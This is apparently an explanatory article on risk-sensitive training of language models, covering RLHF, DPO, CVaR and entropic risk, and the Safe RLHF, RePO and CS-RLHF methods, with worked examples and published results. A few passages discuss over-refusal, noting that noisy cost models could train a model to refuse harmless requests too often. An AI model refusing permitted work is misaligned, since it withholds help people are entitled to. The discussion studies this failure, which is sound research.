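# Risk-sensitive and sequential training objectives for language models in safety-critical use

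## How language models are trained on average scores, and what an average leaves out

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and uses tools. In much of post-training, the model produces responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities to raise the expected score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of such algorithms back to one objective, the average score of a sampled response.

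Risk-sensitive objectives replace or supplement the average score with a quantity that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Much of the mathematics comes from finance, where a small chance of ruin has long been given more weight than it has in the mean. Researchers want to apply it to language models for particular uses. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) name medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management. Sequential objectives make a separate change to standard practice by attaching scores or penalties to the individual tokens of a response, whereas the usual method scores only the finished text.

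### Generation as a sequence of choices

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the version for text. The state is the prompt x plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the current state to form the next one. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits a special end-of-sequence token, when the reward is the score of the whole response.

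The language model itself is the policy, written π: the rule that gives every possible next token its probability. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y, so the logarithm is a sum over positions t:

log π(y|x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_t−1)

When a language model appends "not" to a sentence, the result is always that sentence with "not" at the end, whereas a robot that pushes a box cannot be sure where the box will end up. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) writes this certainty as a transition probability of 1. In a single exchange with a fixed scoring rule, chance therefore affects only which prompt arrives and which tokens the model samples. Results are less predictable for agents that run commands and read the output, because what a command does can depend on facts that the model has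 not seen.

A coarser description, which reinforcement learning researchers call a contextual bandit, treats the whole response as a single action in a one-step episode. It assigns a response the same value as the token-by-token description does, but it has no intermediate steps, so it can't show where an answer went wrong.

### From comparisons to a score

For mathematics and code a program can often check the answer. For advice, explanation or tone no such checker exists, and developers train a reward model instead: a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. The training data are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

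P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

Here r is the reward and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance and a gap of 5 gives it a 99.3% chance. Training the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded comparisons, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one the annotator rejected.

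The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy under the standard training objective unchanged, so it doesn't matter for ordinary purposes. It does matter when responses to many prompts are pooled to find the worst 5%, because the arbitrary shifts then help determine which responses fall in that group. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran one open reward model over three public datasets. The responses that annotators had *rejected* in one dataset averaged 12.08, while those they had *chosen* in another averaged −4.23. The paper warns against comparing these averages across datasets, since Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero, but picking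 the worst 5% of the pooled responses would require that comparison.

Severity is also hard to learn from comparisons. When two responses' scores differ by ten points, the formula already predicts that nearly all raters will prefer the higher-scoring one, and widening the gap to fifty barely changes the prediction. Comparing a response directly with a good answer can therefore show that it is terrible, but not how terrible. Methods that put great weight on how low the worst scores are inherit this imprecision.

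### The standard objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the policy. The usual recipe has three stages: fine-tune a model on good examples, fit a reward model to comparisons, then adjust the policy to solve

maximise E[r(x, y)] − κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and sampled responses. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this last stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

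KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The weight κ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. Most papers call this weight β, a letter many of them also use for a risk parameter. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy will find odd responses that score well but read badly. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer.

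Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the penalty splits into one term per token, but the reward does not. In the common implementation that Shen and colleagues describe, each token receives its own share of the drift penalty, and only the last token also receives the reward model's score. The algorithm then has to assign credit for that score to the earlier tokens. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the eventual score from a partial response, and uses the changes in that prediction to assign credit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result equally to every token of the response.

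The Rufus-Air recipe is a fair example of this kind of training in 2026. Chang and her colleagues at Amazon trained an open base model in eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning and moving through reasoning, coding and tool use. They left RLHF to the end because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit. They report that no earlier stage explicitly checks final responses for harmful or incoherent content. The RLHF stage is meant to do this, using GRPO to raise a reward model's score, minus a length penalty, on 75,815 prompts. It raised the model's win rate on a set of hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. None of the benchmarks in their evaluation measures harm, so we can't tell from this gain whether the worst responses got better or worse.

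Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Its starting point is that the RLHF problem has an exact solution on paper:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but the 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues turns the equation round so that the reward is on the left:

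r(x, y) = κ log [π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + κ log Z(x)

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z(x) cancels, since it is the same for both responses. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

−E[log σ(κ log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − κ log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

Minimising the DPO loss makes chosen responses likelier and rejected ones less likely, relative to the reference, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. DPO is popular because it doesn't require sampling from the model during training and so takes less compute. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two open pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that place DPO between supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DPO does not change how training treats risk, because the reward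 still enters the underlying objective as a plain average. It arguably makes rare failures harder to catch, because a fixed set of recorded pairs may not contain the mistakes that the trained model would make.

### Measuring the bad end of a distribution

Suppose assistant A scores 1 on 99% of its responses and −50 on the remaining 1%, while assistant B scores 0.45 every time. A's average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.49, so a developer who goes by the average picks A. Many people would pick B, at least if −50 means recommending a fatal dose. Risk measures quantify this reluctance to accept rare but severe failures.

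The simplest of them is a quantile. For a reward Z and a fraction α, the α-quantile is the smallest value z for which the probability of scoring z or less reaches α:

q_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α}

Liu and colleagues call this α-quantile of the reward the value at risk, or VaR. In finance, VaR often means the same number with its sign reversed, so that it represents a loss. For costs, where high is bad, the corresponding threshold is the (1 − α)-quantile. VaR is a poor measure here because it can ignore how bad the worst responses are. At α = 5%, assistant A's VaR is 1, because only 1% of its responses are bad and the threshold falls among the good ones. A therefore still scores higher than B, and would even if the bad score were −50,000.

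Conditional value at risk, CVaR, averages everything in the worst fraction instead of reading off its edge. For rewards and for costs C the definitions are

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × the integral of q_u(Z) for u from 0 to α

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × the integral of q_u(C) for u from 1 − α to 1

"CVaR at 5%" is the mean of the worst 5% in both cases (finance texts often label the same quantity 95%). For assistant A, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of responses that score −50 and another 4% that score 1, so its CVaR is (0.01 × (−50) + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = −9.2. Assistant B scores 0.45 on every response, so its CVaR is 0.45, much higher than A's.

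Many papers, including those of Liu and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues, give a shorter definition: the average of Z given that Z is at or below its α-quantile. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions, but the shorter one can be badly wrong when a lump of probability sits on a single value, as *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) illustrates with an example. Assistant A has this problem. Its 5% quantile is 1 and every response scores 1 or less, so the "average of the worst 5%" is the average of all responses, 0.49. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, correct this by counting only as much of the lump at the threshold as is needed to bring the total probability to α.

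For training, another formula is handier, because it replaces the sorting of outcomes with an ordinary optimisation:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of {η − (1/α) E[max(η − Z, 0)]}

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of {η + (1/α) E[max(C − η, 0)]}

η is an adjustable threshold, and only outcomes worse than η count against the policy. With η = 1, assistant A gets 1 − 20 × 0.01 × 51 = −9.2, as before.

Entropic risk takes another route, through expected utility. Choose a utility that falls ever more steeply as rewards get worse, u(r) = −exp(βr) with β negative. Then ask which guaranteed reward would have the same utility as the gamble. That guaranteed amount is the certainty equivalent, and a line of algebra gives

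entropic risk = (1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, describe how the formula's result depends on β. It approaches the mean reward as β approaches zero, the lowest possible reward as β goes to minus infinity, and the highest as β goes to plus infinity. They focus on positive β, which encourages a model to try unusual solutions to mathematics problems, while safety work uses negative β. For assistant A at β = −0.1, the expectation inside the logarithm is 0.99 × exp(−0.1) + 0.01 × exp(5) ≈ 2.38, so the certainty equivalent is about −8.7. The 1% of bad responses account for 62% of that 2.38. Assistant B's reward never varies, so its certainty equivalent is 0.45 at every β.

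Sign conventions vary enough between papers to cause errors. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses (1/β) log E[exp(βC)] for costs, with positive β so that high costs dominate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] for rewards, where a positive β is the cautious choice.

The same work notes that entropic risk, unlike CVaR, is not a coherent risk measure. A coherent measure meets several conditions from mathematical finance, one of which is that doubling every outcome doubles the risk. Doubling assistant A's rewards to 2 and −100 doubles its CVaR at 5% to −18.4, but changes its entropic risk at β = −0.1 from −8.7 to −54. A value of β therefore means little unless the units of reward are fixed, and reward models differ widely in their units.

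B ranks ahead under CVaR at every α below about 93%, and under entropic risk once β is more negative than about −0.003. The example is a little contrived, because the two averages are so close that almost any aversion to risk tips the choice to B. With a wider gap between the averages, the choice would depend much more on the setting of α or β.

### Two complaints

The proposals that depart from standard training mostly answer one of two complaints, and both deserve treatment as claims to test.

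An average score can hide rare but severe failures. Chaudhary and colleagues made an early version of this argument against methods that cap a model's average harm. Very safe responses can offset toxic ones, so a model can meet the cap and still produce toxic responses. Liu and colleagues make the same point. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend it to agents, where an action that usually works but occasionally destroys something can have a better average score than a safer one.

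The arithmetic is correct, as assistant A shows, but it is less obvious whether it explains real failures. If a model could choose freely among responses to a single prompt, with every score known, always giving the top-scoring response would produce the best average, the best CVaR and the best entropic risk, so the three objectives would not conflict. Even with the drift penalty, which keeps the policy random, the model would rarely give responses known to be disastrous. With assistant A as the reference policy and κ set to 10, the exact RLHF solution cuts the share of −50 responses from 1% to about 0.006%.

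Training on the average score does damage only when something ties the good outcomes to the bad ones or hides the bad ones. In the case that Dong and colleagues study, a hidden fact about the world ties them together. A network that uses the same parameters for thousands of prompts might also tie them together, if improving its response to one prompt worsens its response to another. Training may also miss the bad response, since a group of 16 samples from assistant A contains no bad response 85% of the time. Changing the risk measure does not fix this. The worst five of 100 samples from A still have an average score of 1 when none of the 100 is a failure, which happens 37% of the time.

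Maximising entropic risk on a prompt is the same as maximising the plain average of a different score, −exp(βr). A developer might therefore get a similar effect more simply, by penalising bad responses more heavily. If A's failures scored −55 instead of −50, the ordinary mean would already favour B. So a risk-sensitive method has to beat an average-score method with a well-chosen penalty, as well as one with the original penalty.

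The other complaint is that one score per response doesn't distinguish between the steps that produced it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* that DPO and its variants evaluate whole responses, although models produce them token by token. They make the same objection to earlier risk-averse methods. If a 300-token answer about a drug has one wrong digit in the dose, GRPO applies the same correction to all 300 tokens, including the 299 harmless ones.

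Blaming harmless tokens for a bad answer is wasteful, but it doesn't necessarily make training fail. Over many samples those tokens also appear in good answers, and the undeserved blame tends to cancel. With an average-score objective, the lack of token-level detail mainly adds noise and slows learning. DPO can also distinguish between tokens to some extent. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO in the token-by-token process and shows that the log-ratio κ log [π/π_ref] at each position behaves like a reward for that token. It proves that DPO can in principle represent any assignment of rewards to tokens, and reports that a trained model performs some of this credit assignment even though its training data compare only whole responses.

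The complaint is stronger when the training objective accounts for risk. Applying a risk measure once to the final score generally gives a different quantity from reapplying it at every token, and the two can rank policies differently. A token-by-token method might therefore change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. To show that this change is an improvement, advocates of the method need evidence that it produces fewer severe failures than a response-level method at the same average quality. A smaller drift from the reference policy would not by itself be evidence of that.

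## Limiting average harm, and then the harm of each response: Safe RLHF and rectified policy optimisation

An obvious way to stop an average score from hiding harm is to score harm separately and limit it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for a language model using constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping another quantity, in this case harm, below a threshold. An overlapping group had tried an early version a few months before in *BeaverTails* (2023). Much of the later work on limiting harm during training extends Safe RLHF or uses it as a baseline.

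### A separate model for harm

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge harm and helpfulness independently. Annotators first labelled each response safe or harmful, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories such as hate speech or self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" can rank higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

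The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harm rankings and the labels together train a cost model C, by minimising

−E[log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w C(x, y_w)) + log σ(s_l C(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the *more harmful* of the two responses, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first expectation is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The safety labels therefore give the costs a shared zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, and this zero marks the border between safe and harmful on every prompt.

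### The limit and its multiplier

The goal that Dai and colleagues first wrote down was strict: maximise average reward while keeping C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might give. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and settled for a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, so that d = 3 demands an average cost of −3 or less. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

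min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of {−E[R(x, y)] + λ (E[C(x, y)] + d)}

Training alternates between two updates. PPO adjusts the policy to raise reward minus λ times cost, with the total divided by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge steps. Then the multiplier moves:

log λ_new = log λ_old + α λ_old (E[C(x, y)] + d)

Safe RLHF estimates the expected cost with a moving average of recent costs. λ rises while this average is over the limit, giving harm more weight, and falls once it is under, giving helpfulness more weight again. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.08, but a multiplier of 5 rises to about 7.5, because the step in ln λ is proportional to λ.

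Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each round they collected new responses and annotations and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also wrote attack prompts. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

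Those gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the multiplier contributed. A more direct test replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight ν, maximising R − νC for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as judge, none of the seven matched Safe RLHF's combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a little puzzling, because once λ settles, Safe RLHF also maximises reward minus a fixed multiple of cost. Perhaps λ settled at a value between those tested, or perhaps changing the weight during training helps.

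### What has extended or replaced it

Safe RLHF now serves mostly as a starting point for other methods. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that take images as well as text, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds Lagrangian limits to GRPO. Kim, Kim and colleagues derive SafeDPO, which optimises a safety-constrained objective directly, much as DPO does for plain RLHF, without auxiliary networks. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole cost distribution instead of its mean. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen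 and trades reward against cost during generation.

The multiplier can lose its effect when it is moved to GRPO. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small vision-language model with a reward of 1 − p on harmful prompts, where p is a scorer's probability that the response gives harmful help. Subtracting the penalty λp makes the reward 1 − (1 + λ)p. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation then cancels the factor 1 + λ, so the multiplier doesn't change the policy. In Han's runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while harm on held-out prompts stayed at 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for GRPO with no limit. Leaving the scores undivided, or standardising reward and cost separately before weighting them, restores the effect.

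The multiplier can also fail to settle. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows that the standard alternating updates generally guarantee convergence only for the average policy over training. The policy and the multiplier can keep oscillating, which matters because developers deploy the last model, not that average. The paper proposes correcting each update with a prediction of the next gradient. This provably brings the last policy to the optimum in an idealised setting where training adjusts response probabilities directly.

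### Safety compensation

Even with these repairs to the multiplier, the limit still applies to an average. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 90 are safe with a cost of −1 and 10 are harmful with a cost of +8. The average is (90 × (−1) + 10 × 8)/100 = −0.1. The model meets a limit of zero although one response in ten is harmful, and the multiplier falls. If the safe responses became more cautious and their cost dropped to −2, the cost of the harmful ones could double to +16 and the model would pass by a wider margin, with an average of −0.2. Both models would fail a limit of −3, but one with 90 responses at −5 and 10 at +8 would pass, with an average of −3.7.

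Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, which Peng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, rests on a distinction between two standards. A policy is *expected safe* on a set of prompts if

E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

and *critically safe* if

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x in the set and every response y that the policy can produce.

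Critical safety is the stricter standard, which Dai and colleagues wrote down and then relaxed. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible response some probability, however tiny, so it can approach critical safety but can hardly reach it. Peng and colleagues call the search for a critically safe model "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

### The rectified penalty

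RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, max(C, 0), before averaging:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of {−E[R(x, y)] + κ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ E[max(C(x, y), 0)]}

Safe responses now contribute zero, however low their cost, so they can't offset harmful ones. In the example of 100 responses, the penalised quantity is 0.8 instead of −0.1. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to requiring critical safety. If the policy gives harmful responses any probability, the average of max(C, 0) is positive and the inner maximisation makes the penalty infinite. Otherwise the penalty is zero, and only the reward and drift terms remain.

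Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, the weight λ never falls. Until it reaches a cap, it grows after each batch by a step size times the batch average of max(C, 0), which is never negative. Peng and colleagues therefore describe it as a penalty weight and not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. The usual theory requires some policy to bring the constrained average below zero, which is impossible for an average of non-negative numbers.

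To compute the gradient, the algorithm divides each batch by the sign of the cost. For a safe response, the update uses only L_R, PPO's clipped objective for reward. For a harmful one it uses

(1/(1 + λ)) (L_R − λ L_C)

where L_C is the same kind of objective for cost. Safe RLHF applies the mixed formula to every response, so part of its update goes into making safe responses safer. The practical algorithm is milder than the theorem, though. Apart from fixed scaling factors, cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1. At λ = 15, the cap in one set of experiments, a harmful response's update gives cost a weight of 15/16 and reward a weight of 1/16.

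With λ fixed, RePO's objective is the ordinary average of R − λ max(C, 0) minus the drift penalty, so it is a risk-neutral method with a better-chosen penalty. Ten responses with a cost of +8 count as much as eighty with a cost of +1, so RePO puts no more emphasis on severity than the cost model assigns. CVaR's formula contains the same kind of hinge, but its threshold adjusts to the worst fraction of outcomes, whereas RePO's is fixed at zero, the border between safe and harmful.

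### What the RePO experiments found

To demonstrate compensation, Peng and colleagues picked three sets of training prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near and below zero. Nearly half the responses in the last set were still harmful. They trained on each set five times, with 128 responses per batch. On the set that already met the limit, optimising the average did not improve safety further. By the end of training, about a third of each batch was still harmful under the average limit, compared with only a few responses under RePO.

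For the main comparison they trained Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues released. The baselines were Safe RLHF and SACPO, a DPO variant that trains for helpfulness and safety in successive steps. They scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts with the same cost model that supplied the training signal. They also used GPT-4o to judge answers to about 500 prompts, most of them from other datasets.

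| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
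| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca is a real example of the arithmetic above. Its average cost is far below zero, yet the same cost model rates more than 9% of its responses as harmful. RePO reduces that share to about 4%, with slightly higher reward.

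The experimental setup favours RePO in some ways. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF baseline is the model that Dai and colleagues released after their first round, with a limit of 0. The Llama baseline also had a limit of 0, so neither was trained with the stricter limit of −3 from the later rounds, which would have kept pushing average harm down after it fell below zero. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but on Llama they also gave RePO a learning rate two and a half times as high. When GPT-4o compared the two Llama models' answers to 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, each model won 42% of the time. RePO won more often than Safe RLHF on the other four datasets. Rectification probably helps, but these results don't show how much of the gain Safe RLHF would have achieved with a lower limit on average harm.

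### The objection that per-response limits are brittle

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, share the dissatisfaction with Safe RLHF's multiplier but keep the limit on the average. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[R(x, y)] − λ max(E[C(x, y)] − d, 0)

with λ fixed. The maximum now sits outside the average, so the penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds d. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, and that training would become brittle because the largest violation would drive it.

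This describes a method that penalises the single worst response. RePO instead averages the violations in a batch, so one extreme response counts in proportion to its cost. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does provide outside evidence that strict constraints can be unstable. It reports severe oscillations when a network learns a separate multiplier for every state. But RePO has one weight for all prompts, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that they stabilised their own method by adding a quadratic penalty and training the multiplier network differently.

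The objection is stronger when it is about noise in the cost model. Under an average limit, the model's overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but under rectification, a harmless response that wrongly scores +1 incurs a penalty that no other response can offset, and λ keeps growing even if the policy is already safe. The policy could then learn to refuse too much. The reward figures for RePO show no sign of this, although reward on a test set full of risky questions is a weak check on needless refusals.

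Pandit and colleagues call their approach certifiable because they prove that if the reward is at most R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy under their objective exceeds the cost limit by no more than ε. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward; without that assumption, λ has to be twice as large. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, their λ of 20 would guarantee only that the excess is below 0.5, on a cost scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee also applies only to the average cost, so with costs like those in the example of 100 responses, it would certify a model that is harmful one time in ten.

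Costs between 0 and 1 do weaken compensation, since no safe response can score below zero. The choice of d then matters a great deal, but the published values, −0.4 and −0.5, are confusing. If the minus sign is meant literally, the average cost always exceeds d, so the penalty never switches off and the method becomes reward minus 20 times cost. That would be close to RePO, because rectification removes only negative costs and there would be none. If the minus sign is only notation and d is 0.4, 40% of a batch could have the worst possible cost without any penalty.

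Their experiments support replacing the multiplier. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, human evaluators rated 57% of responses safe for a model trained with Safe RLHF's cost model and multiplier. Changing only the objective raised this to 67.5%, changing only the cost model to 71%, and changing both to 91.5%. However, results are also sensitive to the value of the fixed weight, λ. In a separate test, many responses to attack prompts stayed unsafe with λ between 3 and 10. At λ = 30, all responses scored as safe, but many were much less helpful.

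No experiment compares RePO's penalty with CS-RLHF's using the same cost model. RePO's objective is better suited to rare harms because every harmful response adds to the penalty. Pandit and colleagues nearly concede this when they choose among several sampled answers at generation time, where they penalise each response's own excess cost. They describe this as more conservative and safer than penalising the average.

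### When the cost model is wrong

Both methods depend on a trained model to judge harm. The cost models that Dai and colleagues trained classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two, after the attack prompts were added to the data. Pandit and colleagues report much lower accuracy for Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples. It flagged all 534 harmful responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 58%. Their own model, trained on the same data, wrongly flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 harmful ones. The 58% is hard to reconcile with the 86% that Peng and colleagues got from a Llama-based cost model trained on Safe RLHF's data.

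Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking part of Safe RLHF's loss. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so in their example the rankings push a safe response to a cost of +0.1, on the unsafe side, because another response, at −0.9, is safer. However, the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it counts both responses' safety labels again in every comparison. With that correction, the same response gets a cost of −0.45, which is on the safe side. Pandit and colleagues also complain that the cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals, and this may be the better explanation.

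For rare failures, missed harms matter more than false alarms, and rectification has a drawback when harms are missed. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful answer a score of −0.5, Safe RLHF still applies some pressure to lower that score further, but RePO treats the answer as safe and trains on its reward alone. A confident, detailed but wrong answer about a drug dose could well get a high reward, so training would make it more likely. GPT-4o's ratings provide some evidence of this problem. On 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated 94% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers safe, close to the cost model's 96% on the full test set. On 100 prompts that ask for physically unsafe advice, GPT-4o rated only 49% of the answers safe.

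Han shows how much an error in the average alone can matter. If a scorer overstates the rate of harm by b, a multiplier that settles at a limit of ε actually enforces a rate of ε − b. One open scorer overstated refusals by 0.16, so a 10% limit on refusing harmless requests effectively required a rate of −6%, which is impossible, and the multiplier rose and pushed the model towards compliance. Correcting the scorer against human-like judgements from a stronger model lowered harm on held-out data from 7.6% to 4.8%, though the refusal rate on 100 harmless but risky-looking requests rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. The correction needed about 200 labelled responses per question, and a kind of harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses has about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

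## Training on the worst responses: risk-averse RLHF

Training on CVaR doesn't require a fixed border between safe and harmful responses like the one RePO uses, because CVaR's threshold moves with the scores. Chaudhary and colleagues presented RA-RLHF, the first method to use CVaR in RLHF, at NeurIPS in 2024. It needs one reward model and no separate cost model.

### The gradient of the tail

The threshold formula for CVaR leads directly to a training rule. Set the threshold to the α-quantile of the rewards, q_α, and differentiate with respect to the policy's parameters:

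∇CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) E[1{R ≤ q_α} (R − q_α) ∇log π(y|x)]

The indicator 1{R ≤ q_α} equals 1 for rollouts in the tail and 0 for others. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇log π(y|x) makes response y more likely. In practice, q_α is the quantile of the current batch.

In the tail, R − q_α is never positive, so this gradient only lowers the probability of bad responses, with the most weight on the worst. Suppose α is 20% and the two lowest scores in a batch of ten are −9 and −3. The batch quantile is −3. The response that scored −9 is 6 points below it and loses probability, while the response that scored −3 and the eight better ones have no effect on the gradient.

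RA-RLHF takes a shortcut by keeping only the B_0 rollouts with the lowest scores and running ordinary PPO on them, including the drift penalty. PPO compares each response with the critic's prediction, and the critic also learns only from the selected rollouts. If the critic predicts −6 for both responses in the example, PPO makes the −3 response more likely, although the exact gradient would leave it alone. The shortcut makes more sense when the prompt determines which rollouts fall in the tail, because PPO is then training on hard prompts, where it should favour the better answers.

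### Why training starts with the whole batch

For the first i_0 of its M iterations, RA-RLHF trains on all B rollouts. The number then falls steadily until iteration ρM, when only the share α remains:

B_0 = B · max(α, 1 − (1 − α)(m − i_0)/(ρM − i_0)), rounded up

Here m is the current iteration. On movie reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues used B = 128, M = 194, i_0 = 30, ρ = 0.95 and α = 40%. The batch shrinks by about one rollout every two iterations and reaches its final size of 52 only for the last ten iterations. Over the whole run, PPO trains on about 73% of the rollouts.

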